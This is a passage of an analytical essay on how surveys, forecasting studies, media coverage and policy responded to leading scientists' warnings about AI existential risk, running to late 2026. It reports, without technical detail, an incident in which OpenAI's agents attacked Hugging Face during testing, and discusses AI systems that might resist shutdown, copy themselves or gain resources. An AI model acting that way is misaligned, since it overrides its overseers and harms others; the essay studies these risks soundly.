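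A speaker's motive matters more when nobody can test the claim. If you think there is a 20% chance that some danger is real, your odds are 1 to 4. A scientist with nothing to gain might raise the alarm 60% of the time if the danger were real and 15% of the time if it weren't. Because the first figure is four times the second, the scientist's warning should raise your odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. A company head who profits from fear might raise the alarm 90% of the time if the danger were real and 75% if it weren't, so that warning should raise your estimate only to about 23%. It is very weak evidence, but it gives you no reason to go below 20%. Sceptics who expose a motive therefore give you a reason to discount the warning, but they don't show that we are safe.

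A scientist's motives matter more when we have to take their claims on trust. Anyone can examine Hinton's argument that digital systems can copy what they learn, and it would be just as good if he were vain. But Gans observed in 2023 that Hinton had "seen the Google stuff we haven't seen", and the public couldn't try PaLM when it first surprised him, so people had to rely partly on his word about it.

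In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) argues that a very intelligent AI would value humanity. He says that he is a journalist, not an AI researcher, that he has loved generative AI since he first tried ChatGPT, and that he has taken no money from the companies that make it. These disclosures help readers allow for his enthusiasm.

Motives matter most for claims about what happens inside AI companies. Coxon wrote that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Outsiders can't check what those employees say in private, so they have to ask whether Coxon had a reason to exaggerate and whether colleagues with different interests give the same account.

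## What do surveys and persuasion experiments add?

Most AI researchers never give interviews about extinction, and those who do disagree unusually widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists public estimates from 0% for LeCun, through about 50% for Hinton and Christiano, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. Surveys reach the researchers between these extremes. Experiments record what people believed before they heard an argument, so we don't have to rely on their memories.

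### Four surveys of the field

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading AI journals. It asks them when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a more demanding standard than human-level AI. It also asks what probability they give to an outcome as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the source for the number of respondents in each survey, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, is the source for most of the details of the latest one.

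| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year by which such machines are 50% likely | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The wording of the question behind the last column varies. In 2016 AI Impacts asked about the long-run effect of advanced AI, with "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" as the worst of five options. Later it also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. This second question is close to the definition of existential risk used here, and the rise from 5% to 10% comes from answers to it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, four versions of the question got similar answers in 2023, with medians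 of 5% for three and 10% for the other.

The 5% median from 2016 indicates that the typical researcher already saw some danger before ChatGPT. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that in the same survey, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI, and only 12% wanted less.

### Did worry rise as timelines shortened?

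The biggest change in timelines came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The expected date moved about 12 years earlier, but the median chance of disaster stayed at 5%. That median doubled to 10% in the following survey, when the date moved by only five years.

The main extinction question has no deadline, so expecting such machines sooner need not change a person's answer. Someone who is sure the machines will arrive eventually, and thinks they carry a 5% risk, can answer 5% whether the machines arrive in 2059 or 2047. Their answer should rise only if they think having less time to prepare makes a disaster more likely.

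The doubling also exaggerates how much opinion moved. People tend to answer with round numbers, so the median can jump when very few of them change their answers. Suppose 100 researchers each choose either 5% or 10%. If 48 choose 10%, the median is 5%, and if 52 do, it is 10%. The average, which doesn't jump like this, rose only from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the latest survey, the figure was 51%. I think worry rose modestly after 2023.

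The response rates are a bigger problem. If only a tenth of those invited replied, and the rest were half as likely to give a figure of 10% or more, the proportion among everyone invited would be about 28% instead of 51%. Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about traits the team could look up, such as where people worked, but they had no way to look up how worried the non-respondents were.

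The sample also probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less. Those people may be more worried than average, if Coxon is right about his former colleagues. But interviews with insiders have the opposite problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes twelve interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026. One interviewee compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented.

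We shouldn't rely too heavily on the dates either. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the answer for when machines would be able to do every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the answer for every task. The two questions are nearly the same, so many respondents can't have had a settled timeline to report.

The well-known scientists who changed their minds therefore shifted in the same direction as the wider field, but much further. Hinton's own estimate of the risk is above 50%, while only 26% of respondents in the latest survey put it at 25% or more.

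### Why can't repeated surveys show a change of mind?

AI Impacts drew a new sample for each survey from 2016 to 2024 rather than following one group of people, and the field grew quickly in between. Suppose 1,000 researchers all put the risk at 5%, and 1,000 newcomers then join the field who put it at 15%. The average rises to 10% although nobody has changed their mind. The average can also stay at 5% while every researcher's estimate changes, if half of the original group go up to 8% and the other half fall to 2%.

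To detect individual changes, researchers have to ask the same people twice. Baobao Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which surveyed both new respondents and some who had answered in 2016. The new respondents gave timelines much like those of 2016, but among the people who answered twice, the expected date moved from 2062 to 2076. That group was too small to rule out chance, and its shift toward longer timelines was the opposite of the shift that later made news.

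In the same survey, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the surveys before and after it. The wording and the sample differed, so concern may have neither fallen nor risen.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. About 30% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% thought it not at all plausible. Nearly half expected AI's long-term effect to be good. The sample is small, and there is again no earlier poll of the same people, so we can't tell whether the attack on Hugging Face changed any of their minds.

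### Do the unworried know the arguments?

One explanation for the disagreement is that some researchers have never encountered the arguments for concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety concepts and their reactions to common objections. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for the subgoal argument. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field found that the experts fell roughly into two camps, which see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent.

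Reading more about safety might make some unworried researchers worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. Someone can also know an idea without knowing its name. Hinton's example of a baby dropping a spoon, for instance, explains subgoals without using the term.

Interviews can show more directly how people react when they hear an argument. In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 chosen at random from those who had submitted papers to two major conferences. Gates presented them with two familiar arguments: that it is hard to give a very capable system the goals we intend, and that such a system would resist being switched off.

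The researchers were fairly evenly split on both arguments. Those who rejected the first often thought that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of work, or pointed out that people have badly aligned goals too. Those who rejected the second most often said that designers would not give a system an objective that made it behave this way, or that people or other AI systems would be watching it. Sixteen researchers said they were more concerned about people misusing AI. About three quarters of all the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

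Gates contacted the interviewees again five or six months later, and 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is a high proportion for one conversation. However, the effect was self-reported, and it could mean that someone had merely learned a new argument, or even become more confident in rejecting it. Only 15% said they had done anything new at work as a result. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2022), Gates looked for traits that would predict which conversations would have a lasting effect, but describes the process as messy and gave up on publishing the working.

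All this happened months before ChatGPT, when existing systems still seemed far from human-level AI. Roughly half of these researchers already found the arguments plausible, so unexpectedly capable systems could alarm many of them without any new argument.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute studied what happens when informed people argue for much longer. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Both groups forecast several threats to humanity, first alone and then in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive reasons.

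By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups had exchanged thousands of forecasts and a lot of writing, but neither had changed the other's views much.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses the worry that these numbers might be too low because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting the end of the world. The organisers tried to address this by also rewarding forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This gives them a reason to think about the answer, but it also rewards them for any mistake that most of them share.

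The forecasters also submitted their last answers on 31 October 2022, after a summer spent on arguments. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, so the forecasts could not reflect the event that several famous scientists say changed their views.

### What would change your mind?

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out. It brought together 11 people worried about AI, all of them experts on the subject, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, FRI). They read each other's reasons, discussed them for eight weeks and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this, and the worried participants a median of 31.

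| Median chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The discussion may have contributed little even to these small changes, since many participants did not attribute theirs to arguments they had heard during the project. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so they had not simply misunderstood each other.

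The worried participants said they would be most influenced by how alignment research went, and the sceptics by the development of lethal technologies and by demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. One question that mattered to both was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points between the two sides by only about 1 point.

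A made-up example helps explain why the effect is so small. Suppose a worried person puts the overall risk at 20% and thinks there is a 40% chance of such a finding, which would raise their estimate to 29%. Without the finding, their estimate would fall to 14%. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and thinks there is only a 5% chance of the finding, which would raise their estimate to 1%. Without it, their estimate would fall to about 0.07%. If the finding comes, the sceptic's estimate rises about eightfold, but the gap between the two people grows from about 20 percentage points to 28 because the worried person's estimate rises by more points. If it doesn't come, the gap shrinks to about 14 points, mainly because the worried person's estimate falls.

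The same piece of bad news can therefore raise both people's estimates and still widen the gap between them. It would take several such findings to bring the sceptic near the worried person's estimate. The attack on Hugging Face was closer to the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for than anything available in 2023, but it fell well short of this test.

Much of the disagreement was also about timing and which outcomes to count. When the Institute asked about the next thousand years, and counted very low human well-being and large falls in population as well as extinction, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried participants' was 40%. The two groups disagreed far more about how soon AI would go well beyond people, whether it would have dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics were also more suspicious of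 long chains of theoretical steps, and a longer argument was unlikely to settle that disagreement about how to make predictions.

### Can argument still explain the famous cases?

These studies don't show that arguments never change anyone's mind. The Institute chose people who already disagreed strongly, and most of them had already thought about their reasons. Turner was already an expert too, but he changed his mind about particular arguments, and a study that tracks only an overall probability can miss that kind of change.

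A small study can also easily miss people who change their minds completely. If one sceptic in 20 would do so after weeks of discussion, there is a 57% chance that a group of 11 would contain none. The median can hide these changes too. If five of the 11 became very alarmed and the other six kept their old estimates, the median would still be one of those six estimates. Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, are well known in this debate partly because they changed their minds. If one researcher in 20 is persuadable, a field of many thousands will contain many dramatic changes of mind even though nearly everyone keeps the same view.

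People may also need longer than eight weeks, or a different setting. Bengio spent a winter and spring thinking about it, and nobody had assigned him to a side. Views can change faster in a friendlier audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to about 70%. They were not a random audience, since they had chosen to come and their initial median was around ten times that of AI researchers in 2023. Answers collected at the end of an event also can't show what people will believe a few months later.

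The experiments fit the individual histories best if arguments and surprises affect people differently. Participants in the 2023 study received many new arguments while the available AI systems stayed much the same. Bengio, by contrast, already knew the argument when he encountered new systems. We would expect new systems to persuade more people than new arguments do, if those people already partly accepted the argument, as about half of Gates's interviewees did.

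### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest project repeatedly asks a panel of experts and superforecasters about AI, so it can detect individual changes that AI Impacts would miss. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers the same people gave to one question at different times. About 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% went up and 11% went down. An average would have hidden most of this movement, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel out.

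In May and June 2026 the Institute asked experts and superforecasters about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article gives the median expert's estimates as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The superforecasters' estimates were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of AI Impacts, because the Institute's definition includes a disaster from which humanity recovers but not a permanent loss of control that kills nobody.

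Survey estimates depend heavily on how the survey defines catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. But an event only had to cause a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion to count as a catastrophe.

The panel also tests more directly whether faster progress makes people worry. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of the catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI improves slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it improves rapidly. An expert with those estimates who went from being sure of slow progress to being sure of rapid progress would become five times as likely to expect the catastrophe. Both optimists and pessimists reasoned that rapid progress would leave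 less time for policy and society to adapt.

But expecting rapid progress doesn't by itself make people more worried. The median superforecaster expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert, but thought the catastrophe about half as likely. The superforecasters must have had other reasons for being calmer, such as more confidence that people would respond in time. Some participants expected smaller accidents to prompt protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

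The Institute finished collecting these answers on 10 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If it asks the same people the same questions again, it can count how many changed their answers after the attack, and in which direction.

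## How did these scientists affect news coverage and policy?

When Hinton announced in May 2023 that he had left Google, he said he was getting a request to talk every two minutes. Fortune (2023) reported that he planned to share his views with Senator Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House. In September 2026 Sanders hosted him at the US Capitol. Congress had still passed no law to deal with the danger Hinton had described in 2023, and he warned that it had about a year to act.

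### Hinton leaves Google

The New York Times, which broke the news that Hinton had left Google, called him "the Godfather of A.I.", and other news outlets did too. The nickname gave readers who had never heard of neural networks a reason to listen to him. Hinton immediately wrote on Twitter that the newspaper had wrongly implied he left to criticise Google. He said he left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

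AI was already a big story by then. The Columbia Journalism Review found that online coverage of ChatGPT really picked up in January and February 2023, around the time Microsoft built a chatbot into its Bing search engine. Journalists were also already familiar with the idea that AI might end humanity. A University of Nottingham blog post on the British press traces the idea through Ray Kurzweil in the early 2000s, Nick Bostrom, and the opening of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk in 2012.

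Hinton gave reporters a better story, in which an inventor warned the world about his own invention. In June 2023 the words "THE END OF HUMANITY" filled the cover of TIME, with the letters A and I highlighted. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* uses that cover as an example of how the media was "flooded with doomsday scenarios". Much of this coverage would probably have appeared without Hinton, because ChatGPT was so popular and the letter calling for a pause had come out more than a month before he resigned, though few other people's resignations would have made world news.

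### Two stories that changed as they spread

A BBC headline said Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies having told the BBC this. However, Fortune's report on the same interview printed the quote "You could say I feel lost" soon after a remark he agrees he made. Both accounts could be true if he used the word about his situation but not about his life's work, though only a recording could settle what he said.

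Fortune's headline went further than the BBC's and said that Bengio "has regrets". The closest he comes to expressing regret in the article is a comparison with climate change, where he says it would have been better not to put so much carbon in the atmosphere. Fortune also opened the article by saying that all three winners of the Turing Award had begun warning the industry to slow down, but later quoted LeCun asking why anyone would want to slow the progress of science. Anyone who read only the opening would have thought LeCun held the opposite view.

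Hofstadter's podcast interview came out in June 2023, and an internet forum user posted excerpts under a title about him changing his mind on deep learning and AI risk. An AI newsletter used nearly the same words as a headline. The columnist David Brooks saw the headline, listened to the podcast and phoned Hofstadter, then wrote about him in the New York Times on 13 July.

Brooks checked the story with Hofstadter, which many journalists did not do with Bengio's story. Even so, the story became simpler as it was retold. The forum title and the newsletter mentioned AI risk, although Hofstadter had said little about extinction except that it was conceivable. Brooks wrote that ChatGPT and similar systems had transformed Hofstadter's thinking since 2018, but left out the alarm Hofstadter had expressed at Google in 2014. The column's headline, "Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed", was a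 quotation. In the podcast, Hofstadter had been describing how traumatic it is to think this, and when asked about timing, he had said that part of him had no idea.

Brooks usually discounted predictions of human-level AI from technology executives because he thought they did not understand how deep the human mind is, but he could not say that about Hofstadter. He wrote in the column that Hofstadter had not "fully converted" him, but that he believed in the limits of AI "a lot less fervently than I did last week".

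### What did the coverage do to readers?

Some critics thought there was far too much of this coverage. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic article on how the public discusses risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the Washington Post described the threat as purely hypothetical. These critics worried that people who read about extinction would care less about biased software or false information.

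In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk made people less concerned about immediate harms. They had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines and opening lines of real news stories in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ. The 10,800 participants, from the United States and Britain, saw five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. All of them then rated various risks.

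The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently make participants care less about immediate harms, which most considered more likely.

One result did suggest that headlines about extinction distract people from immediate harms. In the second of the three experiments, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were right to treat this result with suspicion. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment, and they had listed 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

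The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, not after months of news. They also did not compare a warning from a famous scientist with the same warning from somebody else, so we can't tell how much Hinton's name adds to a warning's effect.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that journalists covering AI tended to emphasise social, economic and environmental risks, with large differences between countries. When researchers sorted coverage from 27 countries into six kinds of risk, existential risk was the fifth most covered.

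By late 2026 the public was nevertheless worried. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. By then Americans had also heard about the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, so the poll doesn't show what the scientists contributed to this worry.

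### Access, agendas and rules

Scientists trying to influence policy may get people in power to listen to them (access), to discuss a problem or proposal they would otherwise have ignored (agenda-setting), or to adopt laws or orders that companies have to follow. Access alone doesn't show influence, because a senator may meet with a scientist and do nothing afterwards.

| Event | Access | Effect on the agenda | Rules |
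|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | None needed | Made a pause a subject of public debate | None |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None needed | Politicians were still citing it in 2026 | None |
| Bengio's Senate testimony, July 2023 | A Senate subcommittee | Hard to separate from other testimony | None |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Bengio chosen to lead an international report | Governments acknowledged possible catastrophic harm | None that bind companies |
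| SB 1047, 2024 | California's legislators and governor | Passed by the legislature | Vetoed; a weaker law followed in 2025 |
| Hinton's Nobel Prize, October 2024 | Easier access to audiences and politicians | No separate effect on record | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None needed | A similar ban reached Congress in 2026 | None |
| Hinton's briefing, September 2026 | Members of both houses of Congress | Added to talks already under way | None by early December |

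### The two letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, organised the pause letter. The letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a pause if the developers refused. Bengio, the first signatory, signed partly because he had realised that someone could turn an apparently harmless model to malicious purposes at almost no cost.

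No leading company paused. Musk, who also signed, had just founded his own AI company. The letter would probably have made the news without Bengio, because Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed it. But without him, it would have been easier to dismiss as the work of people who did not build neural networks.

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement on extinction ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war but did not propose a policy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it. Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* lists politicians among the signatories, including a former president of Estonia and the California congressman Ted Lieu.

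People still quote the statement much more than they act on it. In April 2026, Sanders cited it at a panel of Chinese and American researchers, then complained that the Senate had had "no serious discussion" of the threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). David Krueger, Bengio's former student, told the same panel that governments had done little in response to three years of warnings.

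### From the Senate to Bletchley

Bengio testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, alongside Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei. In the title of his post about the testimony, he warned of threats to "democracy, society and national security", which senators can act on more easily than extinction. But the Senate had already heard from Sam Altman in May, and it would have found other witnesses if Bengio had declined.

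That October, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. It is unclear how much the scientists influenced the order, since AI companies and many other advisers had also been talking to the White House. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* notes that President Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office.

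The scientists are more likely to have contributed to the Bletchley summit. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced it on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement. But he had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in May, before the statement came out, and he wanted Britain to be a leader in AI. Suppose a summit like this had a 70% chance of happening without the scientists' warnings and a 90% chance with them. Then, given that it did happen, there is only about a 22% chance (20 in 90) that it needed their warnings. The real numbers are unknown, but the calculation shows why we can't credit the scientists with everything that happened after they spoke.

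At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration placed no obligations on companies. The participants also agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, and the British government asked Bengio to chair it.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, came out in an interim version in May 2024, followed by the first full report in January 2025 and another in 2026. Around 100 experts contributed, and about 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. Like the UN's climate reports, it summarises the evidence for governments without recommending particular policies. It gives Bengio lasting access to governments and gives ministers a common set of facts, but it does not oblige them to act.

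Someone else could have chaired the report, but Bengio's reputation probably made it easier to recruit people who disagreed with one another. His appointment also put a man with well-known views in charge of a document meant to be neutral. His co-authors' disagreements and the report's inclusion of evidence on both sides provide some protection against bias.

Bengio was more directly involved in rulemaking in Europe. He chaired one of the expert groups that drafted a code of practice for companies complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the Act is binding. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before Bengio changed his mind, so he can take some credit for the details but not for the law itself.

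### SB 1047

California came closer than Congress to passing the kind of law these scientists wanted. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down completely. They would also have been liable for certain catastrophic harms if they had not taken reasonable care.

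Hinton, Bengio and Russell publicly supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. LeCun, Andrew Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. He objected that it applied only to the largest models, regardless of whether they were used for something risky, and could give the public a false sense of security.

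Expert support may matter less when experts disagree. A governor who knows little about neural networks can't easily tell whether Hinton or LeCun is right, so he may listen instead to the companies and voters he already hears from. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Li and others to advise him on an alternative, and in September 2025 he signed a weaker bill from Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to be able to shut their models down.

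SB 53 might not exist if SB 1047 had not got as far as it did. But Wiener and the advocacy groups behind SB 1047 did most of the work on that bill and would probably have introduced it without Hinton or Bengio. The scientists' support made it harder for opponents to say that nobody serious believed in the danger, but it didn't prevent the veto.

### The Nobel Prize and the call for a ban

Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024 for their work on neural networks. The prize gave journalists another reason to quote Hinton's views on extinction, though it was unrelated to those views. HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) notes that the international press now regularly calls him a Nobel laureate as well as the godfather of AI.

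The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, introduced Hinton in both ways when he appeared at the university with Sanders in November 2025. They talked about how AI could replace jobs and worsen inequality, subjects Sanders had campaigned on for decades. The prize may have helped fill the hall, but Hinton had been in demand since 2023, and he and Sanders would probably have worked together without it.

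In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed another statement published by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. This was a much bigger request than the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

Eleven months later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that went further still. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

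The scientists' statement may have helped to set the agenda by making a ban seem less outlandish. But a senator could have thought of a ban without them, and the attack on Hugging Face gave him a much stronger reason to act on the idea.

### The briefing of September 2026

By 10 September 2026, Sanders had announced a private briefing for senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. The briefing took place on 16 September, and members of the House also attended. Because it was not a formal hearing, nobody testified under oath or kept an official record, and the public knows only what participants told reporters.

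Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year", as NDTV Profit (2026) reports. He called the attack on Hugging Face a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI was now designing better AI.

Sanders had invited members of both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came. Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity was enough reason to take the risk seriously, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026), which drew on NBC News and AFP. He also thought Congress was not ready to seek a global solution. When he asked the Senate to fast-track his bill to keep AI agents under human control, his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it, and Kennedy complained that Congress couldn't get even simple things done.

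Other Republicans were worried too. Representative Anna Paulina Luna had called for a special session on AI, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, was discussing a bill on catastrophic risks with Democrats. Some Republicans may have stayed away because Sanders was the host. An expert who needs support from both parties may therefore lose some Republican support by appearing with one of the Senate's most left-wing members, though no Republican leader had offered Hinton a similar platform.

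Congress would almost certainly have been alarmed without Hinton, though he gave worried politicians an authority to quote. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described the alarm five days before the briefing and linked it to warnings from inside Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* also names Coxon's resignation as the trigger, followed by Amodei's call to slow down. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had demanded a classified briefing for all senators on 14 September.

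Lieu, the congressman who had signed the extinction statement, had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that they did so two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Like SB 1047, the bill would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and would require developers to be able to shut them down. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

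But the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. The attack that prompted the bill began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill as written might not have covered it.

The Senate talks lost momentum soon after the briefing. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Trump had dismissed the AI industry's call for regulation as a "hoax", according to Abraham and Kalia (2026), and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that emergency rules would lose the race to China. These objections had little to do with whether Hinton was right about the technology, so more expert testimony would probably not have answered them.

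On the day the talks stalled, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. More than two months later, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* quoted Stuart Russell comparing the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette.

Sanders spoke in the Senate on 2 December and called AI a national emergency. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he asked people not to rely on his opinion, because he was not an expert, and quoted Hinton and Bengio instead. Although he wanted to raise the alarm, he used the lower of Hinton's two estimates of the chance of extinction, 10 to 20%.

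No vote followed, and only the president can formally declare a national emergency. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that the bill had not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September. But Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, and Sanders planned to reintroduce the bill in January. The election improved its prospects far more than the briefing had, although Democrats disagree about a ban.

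Voters also had concerns other than existential risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Some of them may have objected to a noisy data centre nearby without ever having thought about superintelligence.

### Did the attention displace other work?

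*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi can't show whether worry about extinction displaced other concerns in government, since the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make harms that researchers have already documented less visible.

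Warnings about extinction could plausibly take attention away from present harms, because a parliament has limited time, but this depends on whether total attention to AI grows. Suppose a senator spends ten hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms. After hearing Hinton speak, she decides to give 40% of her AI time to extinction. If she still spends ten hours on AI, present harms lose four hours. If she becomes concerned enough to spend 20 hours, present harms get 12, two more than before, even though their share has fallen. A critic could therefore be right that present harms get a smaller share of her attention, even if a defender is right that they get more hours.

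Some critics also blame talk of extinction for drawing money and publicity to AI companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

Neither group of critics got much of what it wanted from the US Congress. Congress did pass a law in 2025 against sharing intimate images without consent, including ones made with AI. But the Republicans who led both houses in 2025 and 2026 mostly concentrated on innovation, as WFTV reports, and made no major push for safeguards. The Democratic senator John Hickenlooper said in November 2026 that there was "a perception that we haven't done anything". He wanted independent evaluators to test AI systems. This could help with both groups' concerns, because evaluators can check a model for bias and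 for its ability to break into other companies' computers.
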